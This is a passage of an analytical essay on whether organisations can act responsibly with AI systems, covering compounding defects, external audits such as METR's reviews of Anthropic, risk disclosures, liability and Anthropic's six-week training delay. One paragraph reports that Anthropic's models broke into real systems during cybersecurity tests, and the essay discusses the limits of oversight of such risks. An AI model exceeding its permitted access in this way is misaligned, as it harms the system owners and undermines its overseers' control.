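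The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed from a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

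### Standards for auditors

Access doesn't make an auditor independent. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in a September commentary, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR would fail the rules that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

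The last point is the most serious for accountability, because METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a release. Its reviews suggest that the social ties haven't made it uncritical. In May, for example, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. However, readers can't tell from published criticism what the reviewers failed to look for.

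Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors also lack the standards they would need to audit the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about this risk, and nobody has settled how to measure it. On this view, even a perfectly independent auditor would have to rely on personal judgement, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards. The objection applies much less to the hiring tool, because an auditor can count lost pages and wrongful rejections with existing methods.

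### The case for audits

Defenders of audits don't claim that an audit can prove a system safe. Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. They describe the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider this an advantage in a fast-moving industry. Commercial aviation, which has long relied on checklists and records that others can inspect, has about one accident per two million flights, though many other things also make flying safe.

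Anthropic argues, more practically, that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. In its view, letting outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions is better than involving no outsiders. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise, although those examiners have the authority of the state.

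Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditor starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than the first, although Claude may overlook the same things in the records that it overlooked during the tests.

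Defenders of AI audits most often compare them to financial auditing, which also began badly. When companies started to keep their accounts on computers in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual methods, working "around the computer". According to Raji and colleagues, it took a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law in the 1970s to make companies build proper controls into these systems, which auditors then had to examine directly. AI audits may be at a similar early stage.

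Financial auditors also have a rule for accumulation. An international standard, ISA 450, requires them to list the errors they find, apart from trivial ones, and to judge whether the uncorrected errors matter individually or together. Suppose an error of €1 million would mislead a company's investors. Thirty errors of €50,000 would each be too small to matter, but if they all inflate profits, they add up to €1.5 million and the auditor can't ignore them. An AI auditor could keep the same kind of list, but would first have to express the faults in a common unit, such as wrongful rejections, and would also have to test the faults together, since they may compound.

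## The argument that organisations cannot meet the standard

Neither the main risk frameworks nor the usual audits require an organisation to test how two faults combine. An organisation that doesn't know how its AI system's faults combine can't know how much harm the system does. This suggests an argument that organisations cannot meet the responsibility standard, meaning the level of foresight, care, control and repair an organisation must reach to count as having acted responsibly.

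1. The harm an AI system does depends on how defects from several stages combine.
2. An organisation meets the standard only if it can foresee that harm and can prevent or repair it.
3. Organisations usually lack that knowledge or control.
4. So organisations usually can't meet the standard while they build or use such systems.

This is a reconstruction. Writers on AI have defended parts of it separately, and they might not accept the whole.

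The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is the main reason to believe premise 3, because an organisation that could safely judge each defect in isolation would need to know much less about other people's work. Premise 2 resembles Pettit's conditions for holding a company responsible, which also involve understanding and control. But a company that fails Pettit's conditions isn't a fit target for blame, whereas one that fails the responsibility standard is open to blame unless its inability excuses it.

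### How often defects make one another worse

Premise 1 is plainly true in a weak sense, since the harm from a bad score depends on whether a recruiter catches it. But if later stages mostly absorb defects, or if defects mostly overlap, an organisation can manage without knowing how they combine. It can estimate the harm from each defect and add up the results. The total will be too high, which is a safer mistake than a total that is too low, and it would be too low only if defects compounded.

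There is little evidence on how often defects compound. Wu, Jiang and colleagues found only one clear case in their tests of biased agents, and Nilayam and Nayak found that some links between components amplify disturbances while others absorb them. Neither study used a representative sample of AI systems, so they can't show what share of defects compound. Records of real incidents don't help much either, because they describe how a system behaved with all its defects present, not how it would have behaved with only one of them.

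An organisation could allow for compounding with a safety margin. In the one clear result, the joint effect was about twice the sum of the separate effects, so doubling the sum would have been roughly right. But such a margin fails when each defect is harmless alone. Suppose every good applicant for the supermarket job should score between 64 and 67, and the cut-off is 60. Either of the hiring tool's two 4-point faults alone causes no wrongful rejections, so the separate estimates add up to zero, and doubling that sum still gives zero. With both faults, the tool rejects every good applicant.

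Cut-offs, deadlines and backup systems can all produce cases like this. Premise 1 is therefore a serious problem for systems that have them, but a much smaller one for systems where each defect does visible harm by itself.

### Whether an organisation must foresee the exact harm

One objection to premise 2 is that an organisation needs to foresee only the type of harm. A firm that sells a hiring tool knows that it may wrongly reject people, even if the firm can't say which fault will cause this. Knowing the type of harm is often enough to decide what to do. Suppose the tool's two faults together cause 800 wrongful rejections, each costing an applicant €1,000, but the firm expects only 600. It then estimates the harm at €600,000 when the true figure is €800,000. Under Hand's test, the firm should make a repair that costs €100,000 and need not make one that costs €2 million, whichever figure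 it uses. The error changes the decision only if the repair costs between €600,000 and €800,000.

This is a good objection, and it removes many cases from the argument. It is weakest where the separate estimates are all zero, because the firm then sees no reason to spend anything. Even there, someone who started from the hazard, such as scores that have lost their meaning, might find a reason to spend.

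A second objection comes from strict liability, which requires an organisation to pay for harm it couldn't have foreseen. If payment counts as repair, repair doesn't require foresight. This is correct where such liability applies, but the law doesn't always impose it. Under the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, a maker can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

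Paying compensation is also different from acting responsibly. A firm that budgets for claims instead of fixing a fault that is cheap to fix may pay everything the law demands and still fall short of the standard. Compensation also can't repair some harm. A Dutch family that lost its home over a benefit debt can't get back the years it spent in poverty, even if it is paid. Strict liability therefore gives a reason to make organisations compensate people for harm they couldn't foresee, but no reason to stop treating foresight as part of acting with care.

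The third objection is that premise 2 sets a standard that people don't meet either. Before the supermarket chain bought its tool, recruiters read the applications, interviewers relied on the recruiters, and shop managers relied on the interviewers. Nobody measured how their mistakes combined. If an organisation acts irresponsibly whenever it can't foresee how its errors will combine, then nearly all hospitals, courts and schools act irresponsibly. A fairer test might be whether the AI system does better than the people it replaces.

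Such a comparison has the practical advantage of not requiring the chain to understand how defects combine. The chain could send a randomly chosen half of its applications through the tool and the rest through the old process, then compare the overall results. The totals would reflect any compounding or absorption of defects in either process, provided the chain measured the right harms and they were common enough to detect.

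But better average results can come with a worse distribution of mistakes. In the earlier example of ten firms and 1,000 good applicants, recruiters who each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independently of one another, make 1,000 mistakes, but almost no applicant loses out at all ten firms. Real recruiters share prejudices, so their errors are never quite independent. A shared tool that wrongly rejects the same 6% everywhere makes only 600 mistakes, but it leaves 60 people with no offer from any firm. Doing better than people also doesn't show that an organisation was careful, because a tool might beat the old process and still contain a fault that its maker could easily have repaired.

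Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. An organisation should be able to foresee the kinds of harm its system may do and roughly how large they could be, and to prevent or repair most of them. Many organisations may still fail to meet this lower standard.

### What organisations know and can control

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on premise 3. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It focuses on what companies call responsible AI, which covers efforts to make systems fair, safe, private and explainable.

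Much has improved since the earlier studies, which found that many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their job, and that some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Checks for bias often began with an informal chat or a public complaint. Studies since 2023 describe specialist staff, regular testing procedures and internal databases of failures reported by users. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking the ethics of AI seriously. These findings are good evidence that companies can learn to do this work.

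Deng and colleagues also found four persistent obstacles. For most of these, they report how many papers mention the obstacle, but deciding who could remove each one requires judgement.

| What organisations lack | Papers that report it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for responsible AI work | More than 120 | The organisation's leaders |
| Expertise and training | More than 120 | The organisation, if it can afford to hire and train people |
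| Tools that suit particular products and stages | More than 100 | Toolmakers, working with the people who will use the tools |
| Access to other companies' data and decisions | A small but growing number | Several companies together, or a regulator |

The lack of priority matters most for the argument because it isn't an inability. Employees told researchers that product teams' timetables and budgets left time for only superficial checks. Leaders often resisted checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the most trouble, since many were struggling to survive.

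An engineer in this position may well be unable to do better. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of the obstacles that such employees face, describes research in which software engineers readily identified ethical problems without a checklist but lacked the power to act. Some feared losing their income or being unable to find another job, and others needed their job to stay in the country. Lack of time is a poor excuse for the company that set the timetable, even if it can be a good one for an engineer.

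Lack of expertise is closer to a real inability to meet the standard. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although other details in the data can still reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend the model. A large company can solve this by hiring and training people, but a company of ten may not be able to. Generative AI has made the problem harder, because a model that can write anything has no short list of outputs to check or groups it might affect.

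The shortage of suitable tools also limits what organisations can find out. Many existing tools assess a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as what to measure or how to label the data. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed new tools for a particular use, field or stage.

The fourth obstacle supports premise 3 most strongly, because no organisation can remove it alone. Deng and colleagues describe a company that wants to check its AI service for bias but needs sensitive data held by another company, which built an application on that service. Better management at the first company won't produce the data. The software firm in the hiring example has the same difficulty with the AI company's updates, which may come without notice.

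The review has important limits. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. Interviews can show how people experience their work, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a company prevents. The number of papers that mention a problem also doesn't show what share of companies have it, since one complaint in a set of interviews may be enough for a paper to mention it. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants (about 80% in one place and 38% in another), but Western companies clearly dominate, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, so they show little about the companies that build today's largest models.

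The interviews by McCormack and colleagues fit the pattern in the much larger review. Thirteen of their 15 participants described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and six said that systematic testing for bias was missing. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so these numbers mean little by themselves.

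### What companies disclose before something goes wrong

Another way to study foresight is to compare what companies wrote about AI risks with what later happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies registered with the commission must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted both incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types. They could compare 1,901 incidents with the reports that the companies involved had filed before and after each incident.

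In 950 incidents, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after, in 99 only after, and in the remaining seven only before. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in its reports before or after the incident.

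Companies disclosed the relevant risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases involving harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies that only deployed a system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provided one. This difference is consistent with deployers knowing less about the systems they use, but it could also reflect differences between the companies in each role, or that AI is a small part of many deployers' business.

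The study measures what companies disclose, not what they foresee. A company may foresee a harm and leave it out because it won't cost investors anything. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is the more likely reason that harms to society are missing. A company may also disclose a risk without understanding it, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the incident databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

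Even so, the study undermines the common excuse that nobody could have expected this type of harm. In 45% of the incidents, and 62% of the system failures, the company had warned investors about that type of harm beforehand. The disclosures are also becoming more complete. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though for harms to society it has stayed close to 100%.

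Premise 3 therefore describes the current practice of many organisations fairly well. It is much less convincing as a claim about what they could do, because more money, time and authority would remove several of the obstacles. The obstacles that would remain are the limits on what one company can learn about another and harms that nobody has yet discovered.

### The option of not deploying

The argument applies only to organisations that build or use AI systems, and nearly any organisation can decide not to. A driver whose headlights are broken can't drive safely at night, but she can stay at home, so the broken headlights don't excuse an accident. Similarly, an organisation that can't foresee or control what its system will do has a reason not to deploy it. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, ask whether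 companies should offer the public a technology they can't make safe, and criticise those that instead add a small warning and leave users to check the answers.

Many deployers would find this reply hard to rebut. If the supermarket chain's recruiters spent ten minutes on each of its 20,000 applications, they would need about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The chain might prefer not to pay them, but it can't say that it had no choice.

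Refusing to use an AI system can also do harm. Suppose a warning tool for sepsis would save ten babies a year in a group of hospitals and contribute to one death because a doctor trusted it too much. If the hospitals refuse it, they avoid any part in that death, but the ten babies die. That they can't foresee every failure isn't a sufficient reason to refuse. They need good evidence that the benefit is larger than the harm, and a way to notice if that stops being true.

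Refusal also becomes harder with time. Before it signs a contract, the chain can refuse with little disruption. Three years later, it may have no recruiters left who know how to do the job without the tool. An AI company that withdraws a model may break thousands of other companies' products, and a company that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. The best time to consider refusal is therefore the start of the lifecycle, where Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues found the fewest tools to help.

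### Competition and Anthropic's delay

AI companies also reply that refusing would achieve nothing because a competitor would take their place. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

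"Someone else would have done it" fails as an excuse for the reason Thompson gave, which is that every competitor could say the same. A better version of the reply is that total harm may rise if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a case of this kind for Anthropic, the company he runs, arguing that a responsible company near the front of the field can lead others to improve. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that "we would stop" if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

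That promise is only as good as Anthropic's own judgement. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry can't restrain itself because its moral concerns and its financial interests don't match. In September he pointed out that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

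Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

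Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities would be a median of two to three days, and thought that this was slightly too low. The delay is so small partly because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. They expected a longer delay from a second measure, under which Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. They estimated that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

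In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two results aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had said could greatly reduce the risk.

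These forecasts estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe Anthropic's next model will be. Six weeks of security work could make the model much harder to steal without slowing the industry at all. So the delay looks almost useless for slowing AI development, but it may be worthwhile as one company's care for its own product. It also weakens the claim that competition leaves a company no choice, at least about waiting six weeks, but it doesn't show that a company could wait a year. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years, which is longer than any American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

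### Four conclusions

People draw at least four practical conclusions from arguments like this one. These conclusions are compatible, but each assumes that organisations lack something different.

People who think organisations could do much better with what they already have will want to improve how they are managed. The strongest evidence for this view is that many of the obstacles come from companies' own priorities, and that practice has improved in only six years. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies make responsible AI work part of ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, give named people the staff and authority to do it, and set up a clear route for raising concerns. None of these changes requires a scientific advance. Practitioners also report that the prospect of regulation helps them persuade their leaders to fund responsible AI work.

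Companies may adopt the procedures without changing what they do. Deng and colleagues cite research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by adding personnel procedures. Courts treated these as evidence of care even when the underlying practices had not changed. Ruster cites a study of large American companies in the 1990s, which found that most had ethics policies but differed greatly in how far they put them into practice. An AI company with a review board and a checklist would repeat this pattern if neither could stop a launch.

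The case for giving up some uses of AI is strongest when a mistake is severe and hard to reverse, when the people affected can't avoid the system or get a decision corrected, and when nobody can test how its defects combine. Under those conditions, better management may make an organisation more confident without making the system safer. The Dutch childcare benefit met most of these conditions, because a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid contribution. The agency could have followed a simple rule against using a risk model to select families for checks while that penalty applied. The rule wouldn't have prevented most of the scandal, since most victims came to the agency's attention in other ways, but it would have kept one more source of discrimination out of a dangerous process.

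Such a rule is hard to write well. A ban on a particular technology can miss a simpler system that does more damage, as a ban on self-learning algorithms would have missed Robodebt. A rule based on consequences avoids that problem, but requires someone to judge the consequences in advance. The people who decide also need to consider what will replace the system, since officials using paper files can discriminate too. For systems already in use, Maitra and colleagues propose remedies that include recalling or discontinuing the product.

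Liability regardless of fault appeals to people who doubt that anyone will ever establish who knew what. An injured person wouldn't have to prove that a company could have foreseen the harm, and the company that profits from a system would pay for the system's mistakes. It could even solve the problem of the two overlapping faults, where each company can repair its own for €100,000 but neither repair alone would prevent any of the €240,000 of harm.

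Suppose the law makes companies with unrepaired faults split the loss equally. If neither company repairs its fault, each pays €120,000. If only one does, it pays €100,000 for the repair and the other pays the whole €240,000 loss. Each company therefore does better by making the repair, whatever the other does.

This result depends on injured people making claims. If only half the harm leads to successful claims, two companies that do nothing pay €60,000 each, and neither gains by being the first to spend €100,000. At least 83% of the harm would have to lead to successful claims for each company to have a reason to act whatever the other did. Harms to society are even harder to address through claims, because often no individual can bring one. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that public authorities should turn these harms into financial risks, for instance through fines. Britain's communications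 regulator, Ofcom, can already fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But a high maximum fine deters companies only if they expect to pay something close to it, and five of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought that fines were too low or not effective enough.

Supporters of assigning duties across the supply chain argue that the missing knowledge often exists but is divided among several organisations. In the hiring example, the AI company knows about its update, the software firm about its extractor and the supermarket chain about its cut-off, but nobody can predict the 800 wrongful rejections without all three pieces of information. If the law required the AI company to announce its updates, the software firm to test the whole tool after each one, and the chain to report its cut-off and results, somebody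 could make that prediction. On this view, premise 3 is true of each organisation alone but not of the three together.

Such duties need penalties behind them, and Karpf objects to relying on outside monitors such as METR for the same reason. Sharing information also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, so one organisation must have the duty to test the parts together. In the hiring example, the software firm is the obvious choice, because it can run the extractor and the model on the same applications. But if the chain adds a video interview tool from another supplier, the software firm can't test the combination, and the duty would have to pass to the chain, which probably has the least expertise.
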